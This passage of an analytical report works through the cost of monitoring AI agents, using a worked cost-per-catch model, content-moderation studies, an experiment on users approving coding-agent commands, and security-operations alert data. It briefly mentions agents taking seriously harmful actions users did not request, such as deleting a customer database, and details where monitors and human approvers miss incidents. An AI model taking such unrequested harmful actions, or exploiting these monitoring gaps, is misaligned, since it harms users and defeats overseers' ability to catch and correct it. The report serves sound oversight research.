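| Running the monitor | 1,000,000 sessions | $20,000 | 11.6% |
| Investigating real incidents | 70 alerts | $2,100 | 1.2% |
| Investigating false alarms | 4,999.5 alerts on average | $149,985 | 87.2% |
| Total | | $172,085 | 100% |

With the weaker model, investigation costs $152,085, and each of the 70 catches costs about $2,458. The monitor described at the start caught 80 incidents, but each cost $3,780, excluding the cost of running the monitor. The weaker model is cheaper per catch because it raises half as many false alarms.

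False alarms account for most of the cost, so a cheaper monitor would hardly help. If the model were free, each catch would still cost about $2,173, whereas halving the false alarm rate would reduce the cost to about $1,387. A developer that pays half the list price for compute would save $143 per catch. That discount matters little here, but it would matter far more for a monitor that cost a dollar per session.

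Each tenth of a percentage point on the false alarm rate adds about 1,000 alerts a month, which cost $30,000 to investigate, or $0.03 per session. The organisation could therefore switch from a monitor that costs $0.02 per session to one that costs $0.05 and has a false alarm rate of 0.4% without raising its total bill. An ensemble of five weaker models, at $0.10 per session, would need a false alarm rate of about 0.23% to break even at the same recall.

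Switching from the full audit in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* to the tuned version would save the reference organisation about $33,000 a month in tokens, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. That is small compared with its investigation costs of roughly $1.8 million.

The assumption that F is zero is generous. Two engineers maintaining the monitor, at an assumed $20,000 a month each, would add $571 per catch, twice the cost of running the model. Spread over a year, Apollo's $10 million would add about $11,900 per catch, and $100 million would add about $119,000, which is more than the $100,000 per catch that the organisation would pay to have people read every session.

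### Safer agents make each catch more expensive

Now suppose the agents improve and only 10 of the million sessions contain an incident instead of 100. The monitor is the same.

| | 100 incidents | 10 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 70 | 7 |
| Missed | 30 | 3 |
| Alerts | 5,070 | 5,007 |
| Total cost | $172,085 | $170,208 |
| Cost per catch | $2,458 | $24,315 |

The organisation spends slightly less and misses 27 fewer incidents, but the cost per catch is almost ten times as high. This is because the monitor still reads a million sessions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, but now catches only seven incidents.

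Software engineers have argued about a similar ratio for decades. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, objects that "cost per defect", the cost of finding and fixing bugs divided by the number of bugs, "penalizes quality". In his invented example, a program goes through six rounds of testing. In each round, writing the tests costs $1,250 and running them costs $750, and each bug takes five hours to repair, at about $379. The first round finds 50 bugs, at $418.75 each. The last finds one, which costs $2,378.75. The work is equally efficient in both rounds, but in the last the full $2,000 cost of testing falls on a single bug. The same happens in any process with costs that don't shrink as bugs become rarer.

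The ratio rises even more steeply in the reference case than in Jones, although the reference case has none of the fixed costs that Jones blames for the rise. The costs of running the monitor and investigating false alarms vary with the number of sessions, not the number of incidents. Only the 1.2% spent on investigating real incidents falls when there are fewer of them, whereas in Jones's first round, repairs make up 90% of the bill and fall when there are fewer bugs.

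The ratio can also give a monitoring team bad incentives. Suppose the team traces half of its catches to one faulty tool and has it repaired. Incidents fall, so next month's cost per catch goes up. A team that had to keep the ratio low would do better to leave the tool broken and keep catching the same failure.

The cost of monitoring should include costs that don't depend on incidents. Jones rejects leaving such costs out for software, because doing so hides much of the cost of quality and makes it impossible to compare testing with inspections, which divide their costs differently. People who read sessions and AI models that flag them also divide their costs differently, so only their total costs are comparable.

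The higher ratio is still useful for deciding whether monitoring is worth the money. If catching an incident prevents all of the harm it would have done, monitoring pays for itself when the average incident would have cost more than K. That break-even loss is $2,458 with 100 incidents a month and $24,315 with 10. An organisation whose incidents typically cost $5,000 would be right to monitor the original agents this way, and to look for something cheaper once the agents improve. The rise in the ratio is not a sign that the monitor or the agents have got worse.

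### Comparing monitors on the same traffic

The remedy is to compare monitors on the same sessions and to report the total cost and the number of missed incidents beside the ratio. To see why the traffic matters, suppose a second monitor also costs $0.02 per session but has a higher recall, 90%, and a lower false alarm rate, 0.25%.

| | Caught | Missed | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
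| Weaker model, 100 incidents | 70 | 30 | $172,085 | $2,458 |
| Better monitor, 10 incidents | 9 | 1 | $95,269 | $10,585 |
| Better monitor, 100 incidents | 90 | 10 | $97,693 | $1,085 |

On the same traffic, the better monitor costs less than half as much per catch as the weaker model. But it would seem more than four times as expensive per catch if one company used it on safer agents and another used the weaker model on error-prone ones.

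Two monitors that review sessions after they end are fairly easy to compare on equal terms. The organisation can run both on the same stored sessions and investigate each flagged session once, even if both flagged it. A blocking monitor is harder to test on old records, because if it had stopped an action, the agent would have done something else next, and the record doesn't include that.

The number of missed incidents matters most when a monitor flags very little. Suppose a third monitor, at the same price, has a recall of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%. On the original traffic it costs $23,600 a month, or $1,180 per catch, which is less than half the weaker model's ratio, but it misses 80 incidents. If each missed incident caused an assumed $10,000 of harm, monitoring and harm together would cost the organisation about $824,000 a month, compared with $472,000 with the weaker model.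 Moving from the third monitor to the weaker model costs about $2,970 for each additional catch, less than the $10,000 of harm each catch would prevent.

Jones recommends similar companion measures for software. One is defect removal efficiency, the share of all bugs that a company finds before release. The other is quality relative to function points, which measure how much a program does, so the denominator doesn't shrink as the program improves. For monitoring, the counterparts are recall and cost per session. When the agents in the reference case became safer, recall stayed at 70% and monitoring still cost about 17 cents per session, so neither measure makes an organisation look worse for having better agents.

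## Human reviewers: evidence from content moderation and approval prompts

In the reference case so far, reviewers recognise every incident in the sessions they read and the alerts they investigate. Real reviewers miss some, and how many they miss depends heavily on how they work. Professional reviewers caught 97% of risky videos in one test, while paid testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands in another.

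### What platforms spend on moderation

The video platform TikTok spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety, according to *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures* (Leesa-Nguansuk, 2025). Part of that pays for moderators, who check posts against the platform's rules. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023. By the first half of 2026, the number had fallen 41% to 3,738, according to Social Media Today.

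*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain, with part of the work moving elsewhere.

Meta pays outside firms such as Accenture for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It has also outsourced moderation to low-paid workers in Kenya. Wages alone would understate the cost of this review, because a contractor's fee also has to cover managers, offices and profit.

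Meta (2026) said in March that it would reduce its use of these vendors as more advanced AI systems took over. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, later began consultations on job cuts that could affect up to 720 people, according to Outsource Accelerator. Covalen hasn't confirmed that number.

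Language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the same reporting, puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year.

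Meta says its reason is quality rather than cost. In its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. On adult sexual solicitation, they caught twice as much as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also describes an account takeover that appeared as a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might consider each of these harmless, but the AI identified the combination as a threat.

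Meta's employees are less enthusiastic. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which staff described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. They also said users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages, and the remaining mistakes may last longer if there are fewer people to fix them. Meta doesn't give the starting error rate or the cost of either kind of review, so its figures can't be used to calculate cost per catch. "13% fewer mistakes" could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%.

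### Why spending divided by removals is a poor measure

Dividing TikTok's $2 billion a year by the more than 500 million videos it removed in 2024 gives about $4 per removal, but neither number is the right one for calculating cost per catch.

The $2 billion covers much more than finding bad videos. Asia Business Daily describes it as money for protecting teenage users and supporting creators. Automated systems made 178.0 million of TikTok's 184.0 million video removals in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. Other routes accounted for the remaining 6.0 million, about 3%. Automated systems remove what they can recognise, which tends to be the easier material. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what gets past the algorithms.

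An average over both kinds of removal is therefore a poor guide to what a human catch costs. TikTok's European figures allow a slightly better estimate. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 5.9% is about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 1,640 for each of the 3,738 moderators, which is about 13 per working day. If a moderator cost $200 a day (an assumption), each removal would cost about $15.

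The $15 figure is still only a rough guide because moderators also approve harmless posts, handle appeals and do other work. Software or users have often flagged the post first, so the figure would cover the human review but not the cost of finding the post.

Some removals are also mistakes. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, more than the 6.0 million it removed by non-automated means. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports that TikTok considered 97.6% of its automated decisions accurate. At that rate, about 2.5 million of its roughly 105 million automated removals in the EU were wrong. Platforms together reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Reversed decisions and false alerts shouldn't count as catches.

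Comparing companies is harder still. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms publish transparency reports and submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million of these records and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. But the data are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, along with the first transparency reports in a new standard format. It found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Earlier studies it cites found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded their decisions in the database as not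 fully automated, so even the split between human and automated work was uncertain for those platforms.

Harmful content is also far more common than incidents in the reference case. TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads, which is 50 times the assumed base rate of 0.01%, and that figure excludes any harmful content the platform missed.

### A direct comparison of people and models

A better comparison gives people and models the same material and records what each costs. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI vs. Human Moderators* for brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from videos that advertisers consider unsuitable. The researchers all work at Zefr, which sells brand-safety services and so has a commercial interest in the results.

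The dataset contains 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages, with 34.5% in English. It has 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid by law. Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and labelled 823 videos as risky.

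Six AI models then classified the same videos without any training on the task. The models received each video's title, description, thumbnail and transcript, along with either the video itself or selected frames. The prompt contained yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

The false alarm rate and the cost per correct detection below are calculated from the study's reported precision, recall and total cost, and the number of risky videos (823).

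| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | Total cost | Cost per correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 98% | 2% | $974 | $1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | 6% | $419 | $0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 92% | 9% | $25 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96% | 86% | 19% | $28 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | 23% | $56 | $0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 87% | 17% | $28 | $0.04 |
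| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86% | 87% | 16% | $459 | $0.65 |

Human reviewers cost 65 cents per video, which would be about $39 an hour if each review took one minute and about $19 if it took two. Per correct detection, they cost about 34 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Human reviewers cost $946 more than Flash-Lite, and the benefit was mostly fewer false alarms. They found about 16 more risky videos and wrongly flagged about 100 fewer safe ones, which works out to about $8 for each mistake avoided. An advertiser might reasonably decide not to pay that much to avoid a misplaced advertisement, but it is probably worth paying to avoid a mistake about an agent that has just deleted a customer database.

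Recall also varied by category. On death, injury and military conflict, GPT-4o found 64% of the risky videos, compared with 96% for people and 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A monitor with high average recall can therefore still perform badly in the category an organisation cares about most.

#### Where the models failed

The models did worse on non-English content, and some of their mistakes came from reacting to a word without accounting for its context. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama, did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", which was about a lawn care company. Gemini models labelled adult content about "sex toys" as children's content. Every model failed to label a video of a person in a furry costume telling a children's story as children's content.

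Human reviewers made mistakes too. One didn't classify a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent content, although all six models did. A senior reviewer corrected the label.

Human review also has difficulty covering every language, because it requires hiring people who speak each one. Kroet reported that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

#### How far to trust the human score

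The 97% figure probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy somewhat. The labels came from the reviewers' own work, and a senior colleague checked a sample of it to measure their accuracy. If that colleague saw the original answer before judging it, or shared the reviewers' habits of interpretation, some errors would have gone unnoticed. The models, by contrast, lost points whenever they disagreed with a label, even if the label was wrong.

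The study's prices for the commercial models are also incomplete, because they cover only the tokens processed, not the work of preparing the videos and maintaining the system. The models are also much less capable than those available now.

The balance of the dataset matters more for agent monitoring. About 55% of the videos were risky. If only 0.5% were, roughly the share of uploads that TikTok removes, and error rates stayed the same, human review would cost about $134 per correct detection and Flash-Lite about $3.90. Human reviewers would raise about five false alarms for each risky video they found, and Flash-Lite about 36. Human reviewers probably also wouldn't still catch 97% of risky videos if only one in 200 were risky.

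#### A less favourable test of AI review

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, offer a check from outside the industry. They set up accounts posing as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden and collected 36,971 videos. Two native speakers in each country labelled a reference set of 100 videos and settled their disagreements together. The researchers compared the output of four models with those labels.

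Gemini 2.5 Flash, given eight frames and the text from each video, did best, but its agreement with people was only moderate. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Flash-Lite is an older and smaller model, but its results in the Zefr study imply a kappa of about 0.79.

The difference may come more from the question than from the model. Zefr's question was whether a video contained specific things, such as alcohol. The TikTok audit's question was whether a video was harmful under any of 13 categories, including dangerous challenges, harassment and "sexually suggestive" content, which often require a judgement call. Kappa also tends to be lower when one answer is much more common than the others, as was the case in France. The need for judgement calls is another reason to define incidents in agent monitoring by recognisable actions.

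The AI review cost about $50 for more than 10,000 usable verdicts, or half a cent each. But judging how good those verdicts were required reference labels from six unpaid people, who each spent about five days on the task, at their own pace.

The model also refused to assess 1.1% of the videos. Where the researchers could link refusals to a type of content, they were most common for nudity. Saffari and Pierri conclude that such models are "not yet a drop-in replacement" for people on borderline cases.

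### People approving an agent's commands

Moderators look for violations as their main job, whereas many people who oversee AI agents do so while working on something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares this user approval with an automatic check that decides whether to let a command through.

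Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic check.

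The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have caught very little that the software check missed. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. So the commands that the check missed were, if anything, harder for people to catch too.

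#### What a catch costs in decisions

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 showed a dangerous command. At the rates in the experiment, catching one such command would take about 7,364 human decisions (1,000 ÷ 0.136) or 1,124 automatic ones (1,000 ÷ 0.89). If each human decision takes five seconds and a person's time is worth $60 an hour, catching one command by human review would take about ten hours and cost $614. That cost would not appear in a monitoring budget, because the agent's users answer the prompts.

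These figures count only decisions per catch. They leave out the harmless commands that people or the check would stop by mistake.

#### Approval fatigue

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the 5% rate, catching one dangerous command would take 20,000 decisions and cost about $1,670 under the same assumptions. The automatic check's catch rate didn't change with session length.

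This is what we would expect from approval fatigue. If nearly every prompt is harmless, approving without reading is almost always correct, and people learn to do it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands were as common in those sessions as in the rest, a 13.6% catch rate would fall to about 10% across all sessions, before counting the effect of the rules.

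More prompts can therefore make oversight worse. Each harmless prompt takes time, makes the user less likely to read the next one and gives them another reason to turn the prompts off. Anthropic says Gusto, one of its customers, adopted the automatic check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

#### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in a product announcement that used them to justify making the product the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands. It also doesn't give the number of testers who saw theirs early or late in a session, so the difference between 17% and 5% is hard to assess. The overall result is much less uncertain. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

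The figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer who saw a command about to delete a year of work might look more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones.

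Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automatic check. The difference is in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own approval mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

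Users pay more attention to some of the agent's requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user knows best. The higher rejection rate shows that people are paying attention, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user had in mind.

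### Which kinds of human review the evidence supports

The gap between 97% and 14% may come from the reviewers' working conditions rather than from a difference in how well people judge videos and commands. Zefr's reviewers had one job, a written policy and up to a minute of video to judge, and more than half of what they saw was risky. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task, saw a single command and had no particular reason to expect a dangerous one. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but the fall within Anthropic's sessions suggests that repetition is part of the cause.

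The evidence is strongest against asking people to approve every action. Suppose the reference organisation did this, with 50 prompts per session and one prompt for the decisive action in each incident. If each decision took five seconds and reviewers cost $60 an hour, the 50 million decisions would cost about $4.2 million a month, twice as much as running the agents. If people stopped 13.6% of the incidents, each caught incident would cost about $307,000.

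Asking for approval of only the riskiest actions looks much better. Suppose the organisation kept 1% of the prompts, about one for every two sessions, and those prompts covered half of the incidents. If reviewers caught 17% of the incidents they were shown, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, each catch would cost about $4,900. The organisation would catch only eight or nine incidents a month, so these prompts could supplement other monitoring but not replace it. Anthropic likewise advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

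Having people read whole sessions is better for measuring a monitor than for finding incidents. Even with a recall of 97%, having them read everything would cost about $103,000 per caught incident in the reference case. Careful reading is valuable for labelling a test set, checking a random sample or deciding an appeal, because the organisation can use a modest number of careful judgements to learn how far it can trust a much larger number of cheap ones. The Zefr study and the TikTok audit both relied on human labels in this way, and both involved a second person in at least some of the labelling.

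The remaining use is to have people investigate what a monitor has already flagged. The weaker model in the reference case cost $2,458 per catch, on the assumption that investigators recognised every real incident among its alerts. The result is sensitive to that assumption:

| Share of real incidents that investigators recognise | Caught incidents | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | $2,458 |
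| 97%, as in the Zefr study | 68 | $2,534 |
| 50% | 35 | $4,917 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 9.5 | $18,100 |

It isn't obvious which of these rows is closest to the truth. Investigators in the reference case see about 71 false alarms for each real incident, which resembles a stream of approval prompts more than Zefr's set of videos. But they can read the whole session, and they have half an hour for each alert ($30 at $60 an hour) instead of a few seconds.

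## Investigating alerts: evidence from security operations centres

In the reference case, investigators spend half an hour on each alert. The best place to check that assumption is computer security, where companies have long paid people to work through queues of mostly false alerts. Published estimates of the time per investigation range from about two minutes to 75 minutes, depending on the survey.

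### From detection to closure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. According to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS, a typical SOC has ten full-time staff, and 79% of the SOCs surveyed run around the clock. Most of a SOC's work starts with an alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of teams respond to alerts from security software on laptops and servers, and 78% respond to alerts from a SIEM, a system that collects logs from across the organisation and applies detection rules to them.

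Suppose an employee's account logs in from Chicago and, 40 minutes later, from Lisbon.

1. A rule for "impossible travel" matches the two logins, and the SIEM adds an alert to the queue.
2. The alert waits for an analyst. Respondents to a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, put the average wait at 55 minutes and the median at 23, according to Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*.
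3. A junior ("tier-1") analyst checks whether the employee was using a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from another country, whether the device is familiar and what the account did next.
4. The analyst closes the alert or escalates it.
5. If the analyst escalates it, more experienced staff work out whether someone has stolen the password. If so, they lock the account, find out what the intruder reached and close the case as a confirmed incident.

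Step 4 matters most for recall. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a mistake there can mean the incident is never caught. It also explains that so many alerts are false often because the rule worked as written but the activity was legitimate, as it would be if the employee had a VPN. Only someone who knows the local context can tell that the activity was legitimate.

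### The cost of one investigation

In the general formula for cost per catch, h is the cost of investigating one alert. An organisation can build it up from pay, time and tools:

h = (w × t ÷ 60) ÷ u + T ÷ A

Here w is an analyst's hourly cost, t is the minutes per alert, u is the share of paid time that analysts spend on alerts, T is the monthly cost of their tools and A is the number of alerts they investigate in a month.

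If an analyst costs $60 an hour and spends 80% of the time on alerts, a 30-minute investigation costs $37.50 in pay. If tools cost $20,000 a month for 5,000 alerts, they add $4, for a total of $41.50. The $30 in the reference case is therefore a little low, since it excludes tools and time spent on other work.

The investigation cost per confirmed incident is h divided by precision. The weaker model in the reference case has a precision of about 1.4%, or one real incident in every 72 alerts, which makes the result very sensitive to the time per alert:

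| Minutes per alert | Cost per alert | Investigation cost per confirmed incident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.25 | $742 |
| 30 | $41.50 | $3,005 |
| 45 | $60.25 | $4,363 |
| 75 | $97.75 | $7,079 |

The five-minute row matches the 12 alerts an hour used in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). The last two rows are the median and average that Kohgadai reports.

When a team provides round-the-clock cover, its cost per alert depends on how many alerts it receives. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about 730 paid hours a month, or $43,800. That is about $44 per alert if there are 1,000 alerts a month, and $438 if there are 100. Cutting false alarms therefore saves money only if the organisation can then employ fewer people or give them other useful work.

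### What the surveys found, and who paid

Companies that sell security products paid for most of the available figures. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to survey 649 practitioners in North America, and published the results in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 300 people by the research firm Omdia. Prophet Security has commissioned two surveys, and Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) covers the earlier one. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers another vendor's survey of 1,450 people.

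| Survey | Paid for by | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, 2026 | Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Vectra AI | 2,992 on average | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Prophet Security | 960 on average | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | Prophet Security | Nearly 1,000 on average, median about 100 | 28% |
| Omdia, 2025 | Microsoft | Not given | 42% |

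All of these sponsors benefit if SOCs seem overwhelmed. The figures are also respondents' estimates, not counts from their systems. The share of uninvestigated alerts in Prophet's surveys fell from 40% to 28% in a year, but that may only reflect a different set of respondents.

The SANS surveys also have sponsors. Elastic sponsored the 2025 SOC survey, and Dataminr sponsored the 2026 one, according to Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. Neither report gives alert volumes. SANS says elsewhere that the 2025 survey found that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but Crowley's report on that survey contains no such figure.

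*SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), sponsored by the security firm Rapid7, found that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. One in five put their frequency above 80%, up from 13%. Only 43% of organisations track a false positive rate, so many of these answers must be guesses.

Omdia's respondents estimated that 46% of alerts were false positives. This is a share of alerts, so it isn't the false alarm rate as defined for agent monitoring. The other 54% weren't necessarily incidents, because an alert about a failed attack or a minor policy breach can be correct without anything serious having happened. Ponemon's respondents experienced an average of 16 cyberattacks in a year and received about 1.6 million alerts. If their analysts investigated 37% of those alerts and found every attack, they found about one attack per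 37,000 investigations.

If each investigation costs $41.50, a confirmed incident would cost $77 at 54% precision and about $1.5 million at one attack per 37,000 investigations. Neither figure is a believable cost for catching an attack, because the lower one counts every correct alert as an incident and the higher one assumes a time per alert that Ponemon's respondents can't have spent.

### Two minutes or 75?

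TechSpective reports that, in the Ponemon study, seven staff are responsible for the 4,330 alerts a day. Investigating 37% of them means looking into about 1,600 a day. Even if all seven people spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each of those alerts would get about two minutes of one person's time.

Prophet's respondents report that an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average. At that pace, seven people could complete 45 investigations a day, about 1% of the alerts. Completing 1,600 a day would take 250 people.

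The two surveys probably use different definitions of an investigation. Kohgadai's figure is for a "thorough" one, while Ponemon's respondents may also have counted alerts that an analyst recognised and closed in seconds, or that software closed automatically. One investigation can also settle dozens of duplicate alerts. The seven people may not be the whole workforce, since organisations often use an outside firm for night-time monitoring or for the first look at each alert, according to Crowley's 2026 report.

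Alert volumes also differ between organisations, and a few very busy ones pull Prophet's average up to nearly 1,000 alerts a day, ten times the median. Multiplying the survey's averages (1,000 alerts, 72% investigated, 75 minutes each) gives 900 hours of work a day, enough for more than 110 people. Multiplying the medians (100 alerts, 78% investigated, 45 minutes each) gives about 59 hours, or seven people, which looks much more like a normal SOC.

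Multiplying the average number of alerts by the average time per alert overstates the average workload, because organisations with many alerts tend to spend less time on each. Suppose one organisation gets 100 alerts a day and spends an hour on each, while another gets 9,900 and spends a minute on each. They spend 100 and 165 hours a day, an average of about 133. But multiplying their average volume of 5,000 alerts by their average time of 30.5 minutes gives about 2,540 hours, roughly 19 times the true average.

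Dividing one organisation's total spending by its total catches is safer, because the result doesn't depend on what "investigated" meant in the survey. The seven staff in Ponemon's survey, at $60 an hour for 2,080 hours a year, would cost about $870,000. If they caught all 16 attacks, each catch would have cost about $55,000. This figure is rough because it combines survey averages and leaves out the cost of tools and outside firms.

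### Axelsson's argument

Security researchers have known about the base-rate effect behind these false alerts since at least 1999. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* begins with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Incidents in the reference case are equally rare, so most alerts there are false for the same reason.

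Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

| Share of intrusions detected | False alarm rate per event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
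| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but raising the false alarm rate 100-fold makes nearly all alarms false. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

The conclusion also depends on how people respond to false alarms. The less favourable detector in this example raises only about 100 a day, which a team could in principle investigate. Axelsson argues that the security officer would stop taking them seriously, and that even 50% of alarms being false would be too many. The evidence came from power stations, ships and factories, because nobody had yet run experiments on this in intrusion detection. Roden (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, later built a tool for such experiments, with 73 true and false "impossible travel" alerts.

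For half of the alerts in the reference case to be real, a monitor with 70% recall would need a false alarm rate of about one in 14,000. The weaker model's rate, one in 200, is about 70 times higher. But the organisation may not need half of its alerts to be real. If an incident does $10,000 of harm and an investigation costs $30, investigating alerts is worthwhile if at least one in 333 is real, and the weaker model easily meets that standard. High precision matters mainly because it keeps investigators attentive, and an organisation could try other ways to do that, such as rotating staff or planting synthetic incidents in the queue.

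*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, rules for when to respond to a detector's signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

The number of alerts also depends on the unit being judged. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* applies typical false alarm rates to individual packets of network data and concludes that each shift would need more than 37,000 analysts. An organisation that judges an agent's actions one by one has a milder version of this problem. The leak-detecting probe, for example, flagged about 5% of calls but 59% of episodes.

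### Backlogs and recall

If alerts arrive faster than people can investigate them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose the reference organisation's investigators could handle 4,000 of its 5,070 monthly alerts. After six months, about 6,400 would be waiting, and an alert at the back of the queue would wait more than six weeks. In practice, teams prevent this by ignoring some alerts.

An alert that nobody opens can't become a caught incident. If the reference organisation dropped alerts at random, its results with the weaker model would be:

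| Share of alerts investigated | Caught | Missed | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 30 | $172,085 | $2,458 |
| 72%, as in Prophet's 2026 survey | 50 | 50 | $129,501 | $2,569 |
| 37%, as in Ponemon's survey | 26 | 74 | $76,271 | $2,945 |

Recall falls from 70% to 26%, while the cost per catch rises by only a fifth. This is another reason to report recall and cost per catch together.

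Real teams start with the alerts that look most serious rather than dropping alerts at random, which should protect recall. The Hacker News reports that in an analysis of 25 million alerts by Intezer, a company that sells AI triage, only about 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. On that evidence, a team could ignore all of those alerts and still miss very few incidents.

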